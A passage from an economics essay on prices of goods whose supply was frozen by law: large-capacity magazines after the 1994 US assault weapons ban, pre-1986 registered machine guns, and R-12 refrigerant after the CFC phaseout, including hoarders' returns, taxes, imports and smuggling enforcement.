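Koper and colleagues write that rifle magazine prices rose "over 40%" from 1993 to 1994, but their coefficients imply a rise of about 73 percent. The coefficient for 1993 is −0.55, and e^−0.55 is 0.58, so the 1993 price was 42 percent below the 1994 price and had to rise by 73 percent to reach it. They appear to have reported the 42 percent shortfall as the increase. Rifle magazine prices therefore rose more than handgun magazine prices in 1994. Rifle magazine prices then fell by 22 percent in 1995, partly recovered in 1996, and by 1998 were only about 12 percent above their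 1993 level.

One reason for the difference may be that some old magazines could be used in new guns. Glock pistols were never banned, and each new one could take an old 17-round magazine. Roth and colleagues found that Glock magazines kept their high prices after the ban, while prices for magazines for the banned Uzi fell substantially. AR-15 magazine prices also fell, but by mid-1996 they were back at their 1994 peak, which the researchers attributed to continuing sales of legal rifles that accept them. The Mini-14 rifle was an exception to this pattern, since it also stayed legal but its magazines got much cheaper.

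Magazines are also cheap compared with the guns they fit. In 1992 and 1993 a TEC-9 pistol cost about $260 in a shop, while distributors advertised its large magazines for about $16.50. Doubling the magazine's price adds only about 6 percent to their combined cost, so it deters few buyers. This helps explain how magazine prices could rise so far, but not why they moved differently for rifles and handguns, since magazines are cheap relative to both.

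Supply probably mattered more for the difference between handgun and rifle magazines. By 1995 Ruger, Sig Sauer and Glock had run out, or nearly run out, of new large handgun magazines, while AR-15 owners could use surplus military magazines made for the M-16. Koper and colleagues also speculate that rifle owners cared less about capacity because fewer of them buy guns for self-defense or crime. Even for handguns, the shortage wasn't severe. In 1997 and 1998 the eleven distributors ran about 103 advertisements per issue for the handgun magazines in the study, up from about 25 in earlier years, although some of that increase may come from changes in how advertisers described their goods or how carefully the research staff recorded the advertisements.

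The researchers didn't collect prices for magazines of ten rounds or fewer as a comparison, so nobody can tell from their data whether those also became more expensive. The scarcity premium on large magazines could therefore be smaller or larger than the rise in their price.

### What a hoarder earned

The same coefficients show how someone who stored magazines would have done by 1998, after inflation but before any costs.

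| Bought in | Handgun magazines | Rifle magazines |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | +79% | +12% |
| 1994 | +22% | −36% |
| 1995 | −21% | −17% |

Only people who bought handgun magazines before the rush earned a high return, about 12 percent a year. A buyer at the average 1994 price earned about 5 percent a year on handgun magazines and lost more than 10 percent a year on rifle magazines. Someone who put half his money into each in 1994 would have been down 7 percent by 1998. Prices also changed so much within 1994 that a January purchase and a September purchase had quite different returns.

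Costs would have taken most of the gain on the 1994 handgun magazines. If interest above inflation and storage together came to 4 percent a year, holding the magazines for four years cost 17 percent of the purchase price. A private buyer would also have paid a shop up to 15 percent more than the distributor's price. If he paid the full 15 percent and sold at the distributor's price in 1998, his gain was 6 percent instead of 22, and he lost money after interest and storage. A dealer who bought wholesale and sold retail would have done better. The 22 percent is an estimate, with a plausible range of about 9 to 37 percent based on its reported statistical error.

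These losses don't prove that the buyers were foolish, because the holding condition concerns expected prices. In 1994 nobody knew how many magazines existed, how many would arrive from abroad, or whether Congress would renew the ban. But people who bought handgun magazines in 1995 paid more than twice the 1993 price for a good that factories would probably be free to make again in nine years. They needed a severe shortage or a renewal of the ban to come out ahead.

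The ban expired on schedule in September 2004. From that day, civilians could buy newly made large magazines and those that manufacturers had stamped for police or government use only, according to the firearms bureau's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons And Large Capacity Ammunition Feeding Devices (SAWs and LCAFDs)*. In states without their own bans, buyers would then have had little reason to pay a premium for older magazines. A few months earlier, Koper and colleagues expected old assault weapons to lose value if the ban lapsed. Their magazine price data end in 1998, so the returns in the table exclude any losses in the ban's last six years.

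### A closed stock that kept growing

The ban ended domestic production of large magazines for civilians, but importers could still bring in foreign ones made before the cut-off date. From 1994 to 2000 they imported about 4.8 million, equal to 19 percent of the estimated 25 million already in the country. Federal officials approved the import of 47.2 million in the same period, which left more than 42 million that could still arrive. Importers may have requested approval for more than they had, to leave room for later finds, so the approvals are an upper limit.

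The government could hardly check when a magazine was made. The law required manufacturers to put serial numbers on large magazines made after the ban, so one without a number was supposed to be old. Importers had to certify that their magazines dated from before the ban, but Koper and colleagues point out that American officials had no practical way to be certain. If a foreign factory had left off the serial numbers, its new magazines would have looked exempt. The researchers don't claim that this happened, and armies around the world had large stocks of old magazines. But old magazines were worth more than before the ban, which gave sellers a reason to pass off new ones as old.

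Most of the imports came late, with only about 790,000 arriving between 1994 and 1998. Nearly two-thirds of those held 20 rounds or more, which suggests that they were mainly for rifles. Koper and colleagues think these imports may have helped bring down rifle magazine prices. Half a million magazines is few compared with 25 million, but the owners of most of the 25 million probably had no plans to sell, so the imports made up a larger share of the magazines available to buyers.

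Officials approved 20.8 million magazines for import in 1998, about ten times as many as in 1997, and handgun magazine prices fell by about 15 percent between those two years. Traders who knew about the approvals may have started selling before the shipments came, although a single yearly change can't show that they did. In 1999 alone, 3.7 million imported magazines arrived. More than two-thirds of the magazines imported in 1999 and 2000 held between 11 and 19 rounds, the usual range for handguns, so anyone still storing handgun magazines at the end of 1998 probably saw their value fall further.

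### Where the old guns and magazines went

The ban was meant to keep these weapons from criminals, and hoarding seems to have helped for a while. People who can't legally buy a gun often pay three to five times the legal price, according to Roth and colleagues. When the legal price rises, owners gain less by selling to these buyers rather than to collectors. In 1995, police requests to trace the history of assault weapons fell by 20 percent, while requests for all guns fell by 11 percent. Roth and Koper concluded that dealers and collectors held most of the surplus. They had worried that disappointed speculators would sell guns illegally and report them stolen, but by the spring of 1996 assault weapons had fallen by about 14 percent as a share of stolen semiautomatics.

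The decline lasted, with assault weapons falling from 5.4 percent of the guns that police asked to have traced in 1992–93 to 1.6 percent in 2001–02. That 70 percent fall probably overstates the change, because police at first traced assault weapons more often than other guns and later traced far more guns of every kind. Local records of the guns that police or crime laboratories handled are more reliable. In those records, the assault weapon share fell after the ban by 34 percent in Baltimore, 32 percent in both Miami and St. Louis, and 72 percent in Boston. Most of the drop was in pistols. The results for rifles were mixed, partly because police records often didn't distinguish a banned rifle from its legal near-copy.

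Criminal use of large magazines did not fall in the same way. In Milwaukee, guns with large magazines rose from 21 percent of the guns police recovered in murder investigations in 1991–93 to 32 percent in 1995–98. In Baltimore, their share of guns linked to violent crime was about 14 percent in both 1993 and 2002–03, although their share of all recovered guns had dropped by about a quarter. The Anchorage numbers fluctuated and were too small to support a conclusion.

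Roth and Koper originally guessed, without data, that higher magazine prices had reduced criminal use. In the 2004 report, Koper and colleagues said this guess was wrong. Magazine prices had doubled, but magazines had not become rarer in crime. Assault pistols had become much rarer in crime, with no lasting rise in price. A magazine is a small expense for someone who already has the gun, and there were tens of millions of magazines. Prices alone are therefore poor evidence of who can get a restricted good.

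Koper and colleagues caution that their price and production analyses are mostly descriptive, so they can't prove that the ban caused the changes. They also chose cities where data were available, rather than at random. The first study estimated that gun murders in 1995 were 6.7 percent lower than they would have been without the ban, but the difference could have been due to chance. By 2004 the researchers no longer thought they could clearly credit the ban with any of the decline in gun violence, and they expected its effects to be "small at best" if Congress renewed it.

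### State bans

CBS News counted eleven states, plus Washington, D.C., with their own bans on assault-style weapons, and a twelfth state, Colorado, whose ban had not yet taken effect. All of these places and three more states also ban large magazines. State bans are a weaker test of scarcity prices than the federal one, because factories keep producing for the rest of the country. A resident who can buy a magazine across the state line, legally or not, won't pay much more for an old one at home.

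*Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), a review by the nonprofit research organization RAND, found "limited evidence" that sales and prices of the affected guns and magazines rise before a ban. This is the best-supported finding about later bans, and it matches the rush of 1994, but it doesn't show whether prices stay high afterward.

Research on state bans has focused on shootings. Klarevas (2023), an expert witness for the defendants in a lawsuit over a magazine ban, cited his own 2019 study. It found that places with such bans had substantially fewer shootings with six or more deaths, and fewer people killed in them. Andrew Morral, who helped write RAND's review of gun policy research, was more cautious, telling CBS News that there was limited evidence that bans might reduce mass shootings or the number of people killed in them.

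States also differed in how they treated grandfathered guns. Maryland banned assault pistols a few months before the federal law and did not let owners sell or give away the ones they had, so exempt pistols had no legal resale value in the state. Even so, the share of assault weapons among guns Baltimore police recovered fell by about as much as in Miami and St. Louis, where resale remained legal under the federal exemption. Massachusetts added its own restrictions in 1998, and Boston had the largest decline of any city in the study. Koper and colleagues think the state law may have contributed, but Boston's post-ban figures cover only 2000 to 2002, later than most of the others, so the larger drop may partly reflect the extra years.

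## Machine guns since 1986, a stock that cannot be replenished

A machine gun fires more than one shot for each pull of the trigger. American civilians can own one only if someone lawfully possessed and registered it before May 19, 1986. After the 1994 assault weapons ban, importers added millions of old magazines to the stock, and factories sold legal near-copies of the banned rifles. Neither could happen with machine guns. A Colt M16A1, the army's standard rifle from the late 1960s to the 1980s, cost a civilian about $500 in the mid-1980s, and one sold for $39,000 in April 2026.

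### The Hughes Amendment and the closed register

The National Firearms Act of 1934 required owners to register machine guns and put a $200 tax on most sales. Imports for private buyers ended in 1968, but manufacturers kept building new guns, often from the parts of foreign ones. The Hughes Amendment, part of a 1986 law that otherwise loosened gun rules, closed the register to new civilian guns. The regulation that applies it, *Transfer and possession of machine guns* (eCFR), exempts only government bodies and guns that people lawfully possessed before the cut-off date.

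The federal firearms bureau, ATF, keeps the register and decides every application to transfer a gun. A buyer goes through a licensed dealer, submits fingerprints and may wait six months for approval (Davies 2018, *This Machine Gun Merchant Sold Hundreds of Fully Automatic Weapons Last Year*). Joy Goepfert, who runs a large dealership in Missouri with her husband, told Davies that a gun "really is not valuable without that paperwork."

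A new machine gun is therefore much harder to pass off as an old one than a new magazine was. Dan Shea, a dealer and magazine editor, describes a group that tried in a column for the trade magazine *Small Arms Review* (Shea 2014). The group moved serial numbers from cheap MAC submachine guns onto newly made receivers (the frame that legally counts as the gun) of expensive models. Even that fraud used up one old registration for each new gun, so it did not enlarge the stock.

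### The rush to register

Manufacturers had little warning, because the amendment came late in the bill's passage. Iannamico, who writes about machine guns for the same magazine, reported in 2017 that licensed manufacturers worked overtime to make and register guns before the deadline.

They also registered parts. An auto sear is a small part that makes a semiautomatic rifle fire automatically, and the government had decided to treat each one as a machine gun in its own right. Dealers advertised sears for the AR-15 for as little as $29. A private owner had to pay a $200 tax to register one, and few did. Licensed manufacturers were exempt from the tax, and some registered a great many.

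Tax receipts give a rough idea of the rush. According to ATF's *Firearms Commerce*, the tax on making and transferring machine guns, silencers and certain other weapons brought in $594,000 in fiscal 1985 and $1,372,000 in fiscal 1986, which ended that September. Receipts stayed near $1.5 million for the next three years. Because the figures combine several kinds of weapons and leave out those that manufacturers registered tax-free, they can't be used to count the machine guns added during the rush.

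Iannamico writes that prices doubled overnight, but gives no list of prices from before and after. A jump is plausible, given the short notice.

### Why published counts differ

The best count of transferable machine guns, the ones civilians can buy, is 175,977 as of February 2016. The register then also held 17,020 older machine guns that only dealers could keep and 297,667 restricted ones, mostly made after the ban. The Truth About Guns, a gun blog, published the figures, which a trade association obtained through a records request.

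ATF's published totals are far higher. It counted 543,073 registered machine guns in February 2015, and its *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2024) gives 782,958 for May 2024. These totals include guns that belong to police forces, manufacturers and dealers. Factories still make new guns for these groups, so the register can grow while the civilian stock stays closed. American manufacturers made 25,310 machine guns in 2023, according to ATF's *Firearm Commerce Updates and New Analysis*. The totals also count receivers and conversion parts as machine guns.

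Counts of the civilian stock disagree too. Shea (1998) gave 177,000, while Brown's *182,619* takes its title from the count in an ATF audit of November 2007. The counts differ by more than 5,000 guns, and a closed stock cannot grow, so at least one is wrong. The trade association blamed errors in the 2016 figures on manual entries in separate record systems. The Truth About Guns reported that owners have also noticed during inspections that ATF's records were incomplete or missing.

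The stock is probably shrinking slowly. Brown tells of a widow who asked ATF to destroy her late husband's collection of nearly 100 guns, and police confiscate others. The 2007 and 2016 counts imply a loss of about half a percent a year. Brown also cites an estimate of 250,000 guns in 1986, which would mean a loss of about 1.5 percent a year up to 2007, but that estimate may be too high. There are fewer than 200,000 exempt guns in a country of about 335 million people, compared with at least 25 million large magazines in 1995.

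### Forty years of M16 prices

No official body publishes machine gun prices. The early figures in the table come from Iannamico, Shea and a retired police officer whose collection Guns.com described in *Investing in Class 3 Guns*. The later ones are prices from completed sales at the auction houses James D. Julia and Morphy Auctions, and on the website GunBroker (2026). The auction houses' prices include the buyer's fee, so sellers received less.

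| Date | Price of a Colt M16A1 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | $500 | Recollection, Iannamico |
| About 1990 | $1,200 | One owner's purchase, maker not stated, *Investing in Class 3 Guns* |
| 1992 | $2,100 | Average of dealers' advertisements for new guns, Iannamico |
| August 1998 | $4,500 | Dealer's example of a price, new in box, Shea |
| Late 2001 | $5,000 | Dealer's recollection, Shea |
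| Late 2003 | $9,000 or more | Dealer's estimate, Shea |
| Spring 2012 | $22,425 | Auction, unfired carbine, James D. Julia |
| October 2015 | $22,425 | Auction, James D. Julia |
| October 2017 | $24,150 | Auction, James D. Julia |
| June 2018 | $22,800 | Auction, Morphy Auctions |
| April 2019 | $22,800 | Auction, unfired, Morphy Auctions |
| October 2019 | $27,000 | Auction, Morphy Auctions |
| April 2026 | $39,000 | Online auction, GunBroker |

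Someone who paid $500 just before the ban and sold for $39,000 forty years later earned about 11.5 percent a year before inflation. If the price doubled to $1,000 at the ban, a buyer right afterward earned about 9.6 percent, or 9.1 percent after counting the $200 tax. The exact final price matters little over so long a period. An M16 from Olympic, a less prized maker, sold for $29,500 in the same month, and using that price lowers the 9.6 percent return to 8.8 percent.

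US shares have returned about 10 percent a year over many decades, or 7 percent after inflation, according to GunSpot's *Transferable Machinegun Investments vs. Real Estate, Gold and Stocks* (2026), a gun dealer's marketing page. At 10 percent, $1,000 grows to about $45,000 in forty years. Someone who owned an M16 before the ban did better than a shareholder, while someone who paid the doubled price did slightly worse and held an asset that takes months to sell. Since 10 percent is a long-run average, the actual return from 1986 to 2026 could differ enough to reverse either result.

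Growth was also uneven. After doubling to $1,000, the M16's price rose about 13 percent a year until late 2003 and less than 7 percent a year after that. Unfired guns sold for almost the same price in 2012 and April 2019, so anyone who held one for those seven years lost money after inflation. Iannamico calls the increases just after 1986 modest. The $1,200 purchase around 1990 fits, but his own 1992 figure is already four times the pre-ban price.

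### How far to trust dealers' figures

Most of this evidence comes from people who sell machine guns or from magazines that carry their advertisements. Iannamico describes a chart, printed on the dealer J. Curtis Earl's catalogs, that showed prices rising 2,080 percent between 1965 and 1979, "a yearly average increase of 149 percent". Earl apparently divided the total by fourteen. With compounding, the yearly increase was about 25 percent.

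A low starting price also makes a gain look larger. GunSpot's *The Best Investment You Can Make* puts an M16 at $8,000 in 2010, which is less than Shea's figure for 2003 and about a third of the auction price in 2012. Asking prices can overstate a gun's value. Shea knew of collectors who advertised a gun at triple its value because their wives wanted it sold and they wanted to keep it.

Sale prices vary with the gun's maker and condition. An unissued M16A1 by Harrington & Richardson brought $34,500 at James D. Julia in October 2016, about 50% more than the Colts sold in 2015 and 2017. GunBroker's monthly report lists only the most expensive sales, so $39,000 may be more than a typical Colt costs. But it is within the $32,500 to $45,000 that Rock Island Auction expected for one in May 2023.

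### Whether the returns fit the holding condition

A rifle in a safe costs little to store and hardly ages, so interest and legal risk make up most of its carrying cost. If interest averaged 5 percent and storage and insurance cost 1 percent, an annual return of 9.6 percent leaves about 3.6 percent to cover legal risk and the trouble of selling.

Owners faced legal risk. Shea warned in 2003 that Congress might raise taxes or declare an amnesty that let owners register more guns, and he told readers they were speculating rather than investing. Some owners lost an exemption. According to Iannamico, manufacturers registered a few auto sears for AK rifles before the ban. He says ATF later confiscated them because installing one meant drilling a hole in the receiver, but ATF let owners keep some that were already installed.

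But the forty-year average is a weak test of the holding condition, because nobody can observe how likely buyers thought such losses were. Almost any return above 6 percent could fit, and a lower one could too if owners also enjoy their guns.

The uneven growth is better evidence of buyers' expectations. Interest rates were higher in the late 1980s and 1990s than later, but price growth of 13 percent a year for 17 years still looks like more than owners needed to cover their costs. Buyers in 1986 probably underestimated how many people would eventually want these guns. Those who paid $22,425 in 2012 seem to have overestimated demand, at least for the next seven years.

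### What sustained the premium

The clearest measure of the scarcity premium comes from comparing two guns of the same kind with different legal status. The officer in *Investing in Class 3 Guns* owns an AKS-74U, a short Kalashnikov, which he can hold only as a licensed dealer's sample. The article values it at about $1,200, while he thought a transferable one would cost $30,000 to $32,000. That is a premium of at least 2,400 percent by the formula used for the leaf blowers. The comparison rests on one collector's valuations, and few people are allowed to buy dealer samples, which could hold down their price. Still, legal status appears to account for most of what a civilian pays for a transferable gun.

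The price of registered sears supports this. An AR-15 sear once cost about 6 percent as much as an M16, and Iannamico reports that a registered one now costs at least as much as a Colt M16A1. The owner can move the sear between many rifles, including modern ones, which makes the same exemption more useful.

Accessories made since the ban have also made old guns more valuable. MAC submachine guns sold for under $200 in the 1980s and were hard to control. A company called Lage now sells parts that slow their rate of fire or let them use rifle ammunition, and Iannamico attributes prices above $10,000 to these parts. Manufacturers can make as many accessories as they like, but each one has to be fitted to a registered gun.

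Machine guns wear slowly, so owners can wait to sell them. LSB Auctions sold a Colt M16 once owned by a Wyoming county for $31,025, and about 95 percent of its finish remained after some four decades. Some war relics need more care, as Davies notes, but owners can replace most worn parts as long as the registered receiver survives.

Unlike the banned AR-15s, machine guns also have no close legal substitute to limit their price. A semiautomatic copy lacks automatic fire, the feature buyers are paying for. Devices such as bump stocks, which help a shooter fire a semiautomatic rifle very fast, come closer, but their legal status has changed repeatedly.

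Collectors and investors make up much of the demand. Frank Goepfert told Davies that his best customer, a technology executive, had spent $1.6 million on guns in a year. Some buyers never fire their guns, and a few hoard in the strict sense, leaving them with the dealer until the price has risen enough to sell.

### Incomes and the internet

Iannamico instead attributes the high prices mainly to exposure on the internet. Before the internet, many Americans thought civilian machine guns were illegal, and those who knew they were legal had to search printed classifieds and phone the seller. By 2018 the web accounted for 99 percent of the Goepferts' sales. Shea also pointed to buyers' rising incomes.

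The timing gives this explanation some support. The M16's price more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2012, as sales moved online, and then stalled once most buyers and sellers were trading online. But it had also more than doubled between 1992 and 1998, when the online market was still new. Earl's chart, if its prices are roughly right, shows a steep rise even before the register closed.

The internet and higher incomes can explain why more people wanted machine guns, but more demand does not by itself keep prices high for decades. Buyers of semiautomatic AR-15s also had rising incomes and internet access, and manufacturers responded by making many more rifles. They would presumably have done the same with M16s if the law had allowed it, but because the register was closed, the extra demand raised prices instead of output.

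Demand could also fall. A December 2010 column in *Small Arms Review* reported that prices had dropped after the financial crisis even though the stock was still shrinking. Goepfert bought guns in those years from people who had lost their jobs. He said that in other downturns investors moved money from shares into machine guns, but that his sales fell when the price of oil collapsed because many of his customers worked in energy.

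## R-12 refrigerant since 1996, a stock that is used up

R-12, also called CFC-12 or Freon (a DuPont trade name), was the standard refrigerant in American car air conditioners until the mid-1990s. It was also used in refrigerators, supermarket coolers and some of the machines that cool office buildings. It is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), one of a group of chemicals that drift into the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and destroy ozone. US production for ordinary uses ended at the end of 1995. Unlike a machine gun, which can survive decades of use, R-12 is lost when it leaks out of a car. The price doubled during 1996, and since then it seems to have done little more than keep up with inflation.

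Demand for R-12 continued after the ban because car air conditioners leak. Fewer than 5 percent of household refrigerators ever need servicing for a leak, according to *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman 1994), a report for a free-market think tank that opposed the phaseout. A car's air conditioner typically ran without trouble for a few years and then needed servicing every two or three. About 20 million cars and trucks a year needed this work, and each might take up to three pounds of refrigerant. Demand after the ban therefore depended mainly on how many old cars were still on the road.

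The ban also covered imports of new R-12. Dealers could still sell old stock, and a US Internal Revenue Service audit guide confirms that owners could still use it. UNEP's *US Production of Group I CFCs* reports that production of R-12 and its closest relatives, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, fell from about 311,000 tonnes in 1986 to 35,000 in 1995 and under 700 in 1996.

### What a pound cost

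The best price evidence comes from just before and just after the ban. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cost of Coolness Makes Hot Topic* gave wholesale prices for the 1980s and the summer of 1995, and the price one Manhattan repair shop paid. Lieberman asked three wholesalers near Washington for their prices in March 1994.

Two sources give quite different prices for 1996. Shapiro & Associates' *Options for the Management Surplus Ozone Depleting Substances in Canada* (1998), a consultants' report for the Canadian government, reports that the US price rose briefly from $9.50 to $20 a pound. The consultants don't specify whether these prices are wholesale or retail, but $9.50 fits the previous year's wholesale range. *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, an article by the IRS economist Boroshok, gives a retail price of $28 to $40. The two sources are compatible if shops charged up to twice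 the wholesale price, as some did in Lieberman's survey.

The rise may have lasted longer than "briefly" suggests. In September 1997, EPA announced that a convicted smuggler would forfeit 11,200 thirty-pound cylinders worth over $6.7 million, or about $20 a pound. But prosecutors may have chosen a high valuation.

Dated prices for the next fifteen years are scarce. At a conference in 2000, a sales manager at the supplier National Refrigerants called the R-12 market "tight, not oversupplied" (Powell, 2000, *Are there enough refrigerant supplies to go around?*). Later figures come from a trade website's article from about 2014 (RefrigerantHQ, *R-12 Refrigerant*) and an undated quote from a distributor in a thread on a car restorers' forum (Larry M., *R12 Refrigerant*). The forum member who got the quote was shocked because he had expected low demand to bring the price down.

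| Date | Price per pound | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | $1 | Wholesale | The Christian Science Monitor |
| March 1994 | $8–10 | Wholesale | Lieberman |
| Mid-1995 | $8–10 | Wholesale | The Christian Science Monitor |
| Mid-1995 | $13 | Paid by a repair shop | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 1996 | $9.50, rising to $20 | Probably wholesale | Shapiro & Associates |
| 1996 | $28–40 | Retail | Boroshok |
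| September 1997 | $20 | Value of seized cylinders | EPA |
| About 2014 | $17–37 | Cylinder prices seen by a trade website | RefrigerantHQ |
| Undated | $34 | Distributor's quote for one cylinder | Larry M. |

US consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1997 and 2014, so $20 in 1997 was worth about $29.50 in 2014. The middle of the 2014 price range is about $27. If these figures are roughly comparable, the price of R-12 stayed high but did not outpace inflation over those seventeen years.

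### Separating the tax from scarcity

Congress began taxing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990, so part of the price rise before the ban came from the tax rather than scarcity. The statute, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 4681 Imposition of tax*, sets the base rate at $5.35 a pound plus 45 cents for each year after 1995, which gives $5.35 in 1995, $5.80 in 1996 and $6.25 in 1997. The IRS guide lists the base tax "after 1995" as $5.35, which could suggest that this was still the rate in 1996, but its own table gives $7.60 for 2000, which matches the statute's formula. The law multiplies the base rate by a factor for each chemical's effect on ozone, which is 1 for R-12.

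The table below takes $9 as the wholesale price in mid-1995 and treats the 1996 peak as a wholesale price too.

| Dollars per pound | Mid-1980s | Mid-1995 | 1996 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | 1.00 | 9.00 | 20.00 |
| Tax | 0 | 5.35 | 5.80 |
| Price without tax | 1.00 | 3.65 | 14.20 |
| Mid-1980s price plus inflation | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Remainder | 0 | 2.25 | 12.75 |

Scarcity can account for at most the remainder of the price increase, which also includes any rise in production costs or dealers' margins. In 1995, the tax accounted for two-thirds of the $8 increase since the 1980s, and scarcity for at most 28 percent. At the 1996 peak, the tax accounted for less than a third of the increase, and scarcity for up to two-thirds.

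This subtraction shows who received the money, but not necessarily what caused the price. Boroshok points out that a limit on production raises the price with or without a tax, and that the tax takes revenue that would otherwise have gone to producers. Suppose factories make all that the law allows, and buyers will pay $9 a pound for that amount. Abolishing the tax would then leave the price at $9 and give producers an extra $5.35 a pound.

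In both 1994 and 1995, the law limited CFC production to 25 percent of the 1986 level, or about 77,800 tonnes on UNEP's figures. Factories made about 78,200 tonnes in 1994, almost exactly the limit, so the limit was probably what held production down that year. In 1995 they made only 34,700 tonnes, less than half of what the law allowed, so a lower tax would probably have meant a lower price.

The unused quota is surprising for the last year of legal production. Makers of assault weapons had more than doubled their output in 1994, whereas CFC makers cut theirs by more than half. The wholesale price excluding tax also seems to have fallen by about a dollar between March 1994 and mid-1995, although the price ranges are too rough to be sure. Smuggled refrigerant probably contributed to both the output cut and the apparent price drop by undercutting the legal product when buyers might have been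 expected to rush for it.

### The floor-stocks tax

A tax that rises on a known date gives dealers a reason to buy early. In December 1994, the tax on new R-12 was $4.35 a pound, and it was due to rise to $5.35 on January 1. If sellers of new refrigerant then raised their prices by the extra dollar, a dealer who had stocked up in December could do the same and keep the dollar, an 11 percent gain in a few weeks on a pound that cost $9.

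Congress prevented this with a floor-stocks tax, a tax on inventory already held when a tax begins or rises. Under the regulation in Tax Notes' *Sec. 52.4682-4 Floor stocks tax*, a dealer had to count the stock he held at the start of January 1. If he had at least 400 pounds of the taxable chemicals, he owed the new tax rate minus any tax already paid on them. For example, when the rate for R-12 rose from $1.37 to $1.67 a pound on January 1, 1992, he owed 30 cents a pound.

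The first floor-stocks tax, in 1990, charged the full $1.37 on old stock that had never been taxed. A dealer who bought R-12 for $1 in 1989 and still held it in 1995 had therefore paid the same $5.35 in tax as someone who bought it new. He still profited from the scarcity, but buying before the tax gave him no extra profit.

Stocks still grew, and Boroshok attributes the growth to the approaching ban, since businesses feared that the move to substitutes would be slow. She reports that businesses subject to the floor-stocks tax held 58.1 million pounds of ozone-depleting chemicals at the start of 1994, up 35 percent from a year earlier, and 62.3 million pounds at the start of 1995. R-12 accounted for 91 percent of the tax they owed in 1995. At the tax rate of a dollar a pound, they held about 51 million pounds of it.

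After 1995, the floor-stocks tax became a carrying cost for dealers. They still owed another 45 cents a pound every January, but hardly any new R-12 was being produced, so a higher tax on new production could do little to push up the price. For a dealer who bought at $9 a pound in December 1995, the tax came to 5 percent of the purchase price in the first year. If interest and storage cost another 8 percent, the price had to rise by about 13 percent for him to break even.

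The price of R-12 more than doubled in 1996, so someone who already held it and sold at the peak made a large gain. Someone who bought at $20 a pound in late 1997 and sold at $27 in 2014 gained $7 a pound. A dealer above the 400-pound threshold would have owed floor-stocks tax each January, for a total of $7.65 a pound over those seventeen years, more than the whole gain even before interest and storage.

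The exemptions from the floor-stocks tax affected who could hoard cheaply. A small garage could keep thirteen 30-pound cylinders tax-free, but a fourteenth made the whole stock taxable. Recycled refrigerant was exempt, and so was refrigerant held for the owner's own equipment, so a supermarket chain could store R-12 for its own coolers tax-free, while a distributor storing the same amount to sell to supermarkets had to pay. Manufacturers owed no floor-stocks tax on their own output, but they gained nothing by waiting, because they owed the current rate when they sold it.

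### Who held the stockpile

Boroshok cites a 1996 estimate that the United States had 90 to 150 million pounds of CFCs in storage. Chemical, car and packaging manufacturers held about 90 percent of it, which was already committed to large customers under long-term contracts. Smaller firms competed for the other 10 percent, which may help explain why retail prices rose so high while so much was in storage.

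Consultants working for EPA made a more detailed estimate for R-12 alone, which Shapiro & Associates summarize. The consultants put the stock at about 50 million pounds on January 1, 1997, with a range of 31 to 69 million. Of that, 21 to 33 million pounds was stockpiled for later use, and the rest was ordinary inventory on its way to customers. Equipment manufacturers held the largest stockpile, at 10 to 15 million pounds.

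People who serviced their own cars held just 1 to 3 million pounds of R-12. Before the phaseout, Americans bought 60 to 80 million pounds a year in small cans, according to Lieberman. By 1994 it was illegal to sell those cans to the public, and most car owners who wanted R-12 had to go to a certified mechanic, which made it much harder to get than a spare rifle magazine was that year.

*How much CFC-12 is actually left?* (Mahoney, 1999) cites a later EPA-commissioned report that put demand at 27 million pounds a year, apparently for 1997, though possibly for 1998. Vehicles took 83 percent of this, compared with only about two-thirds in the earlier report. Large building coolers took 4 percent, and supermarkets, cold stores and industrial processes took about 3 percent each. At that rate of demand, the stock of January 1997 would have lasted a little under two years, or between one and two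 and a half years given the uncertainty.

The forecasts pointed to a shortage in 1998. Some equipment manufacturers disagreed, saying that the consultants had underestimated their stocks. By May 2000 the market was tight, but the sales manager Powell quoted expected enough for everyone who needed it. The distributor URI still lists R-12 in 30-pound cylinders on its catalog page *30R12*. The stock lasted longer than predicted because the first estimate was probably too low, demand fell, and smugglers kept adding supply that the consultants had not counted.

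### Smuggling

Newly made R-12 is chemically identical to R-12 made before the ban, so smugglers only had to make its origin look legal. The international ozone treaty let developing countries keep making it for another ten years, and Russia was also still producing it. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a review by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that has investigated the trade since the 1990s, describes two main methods. Some traders declared new refrigerant as recycled, because the treaty didn't restrict trade in recycled material. Others declared that a shipment was passing through the United States on its way to Latin America, then sold it in the United States. Some also labeled it as a different gas.

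The tax made smuggling profitable even before the ban. ACHR News reported that at a press conference in October 1994, an EPA official warned buyers against refrigerant priced below the $4.35 tax, since no honest seller could afford to charge so little. Scarcity then added to the profit. By 1997, Chinese exporters offered R-12 for about $2 a kilogram, or 91 cents a pound.

The EPA-commissioned report estimated that smugglers brought in 15 to 30 million pounds in 1994 and 1995. According to Mahoney's summary, law enforcement then halved the volume in 1996 and 1997. If that means 7.5 to 15 million pounds over the two years, smugglers still met 14 to 28 percent of demand. Nobody could count these imports directly, so even these wide ranges may be wrong. But smuggling appears to have fallen while the legal price was doubling, which would be hard to explain without stronger enforcement.

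The enforcement effort began in 1994, when EPA, the IRS and the Customs Service formed a joint group. The largest case in EPA's record of 1997 and 1998 was against Refrigeration U.S.A., a Florida company that admitted diverting 4,000 tons of CFCs onto the American market. That amount, about 8 million pounds, is equal to at least a quarter of estimated R-12 smuggling in 1994 and 1995. A court fined the company $37 million and sent its president to prison for 37 months. The $20 valuation comes from the 11,200 cylinders the company forfeited. From 1998 to mid-2003, courts convicted or took guilty pleas from another 119 defendants, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, and officials seized 900 tonnes.

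Enforcement on this scale was possible because most of the refrigerant came through ports in bulk, and a few importers handled much of it. Some traders were caught declaring new refrigerant as recycled. US officials stopped licensing "recycled" imports from South Africa after investigators learned that traders there were briefly putting new refrigerant into mining equipment so that they could call it used. In a European case, a buyer had a shipment tested and found it too pure to have been recycled.

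### Conversion to R-134a

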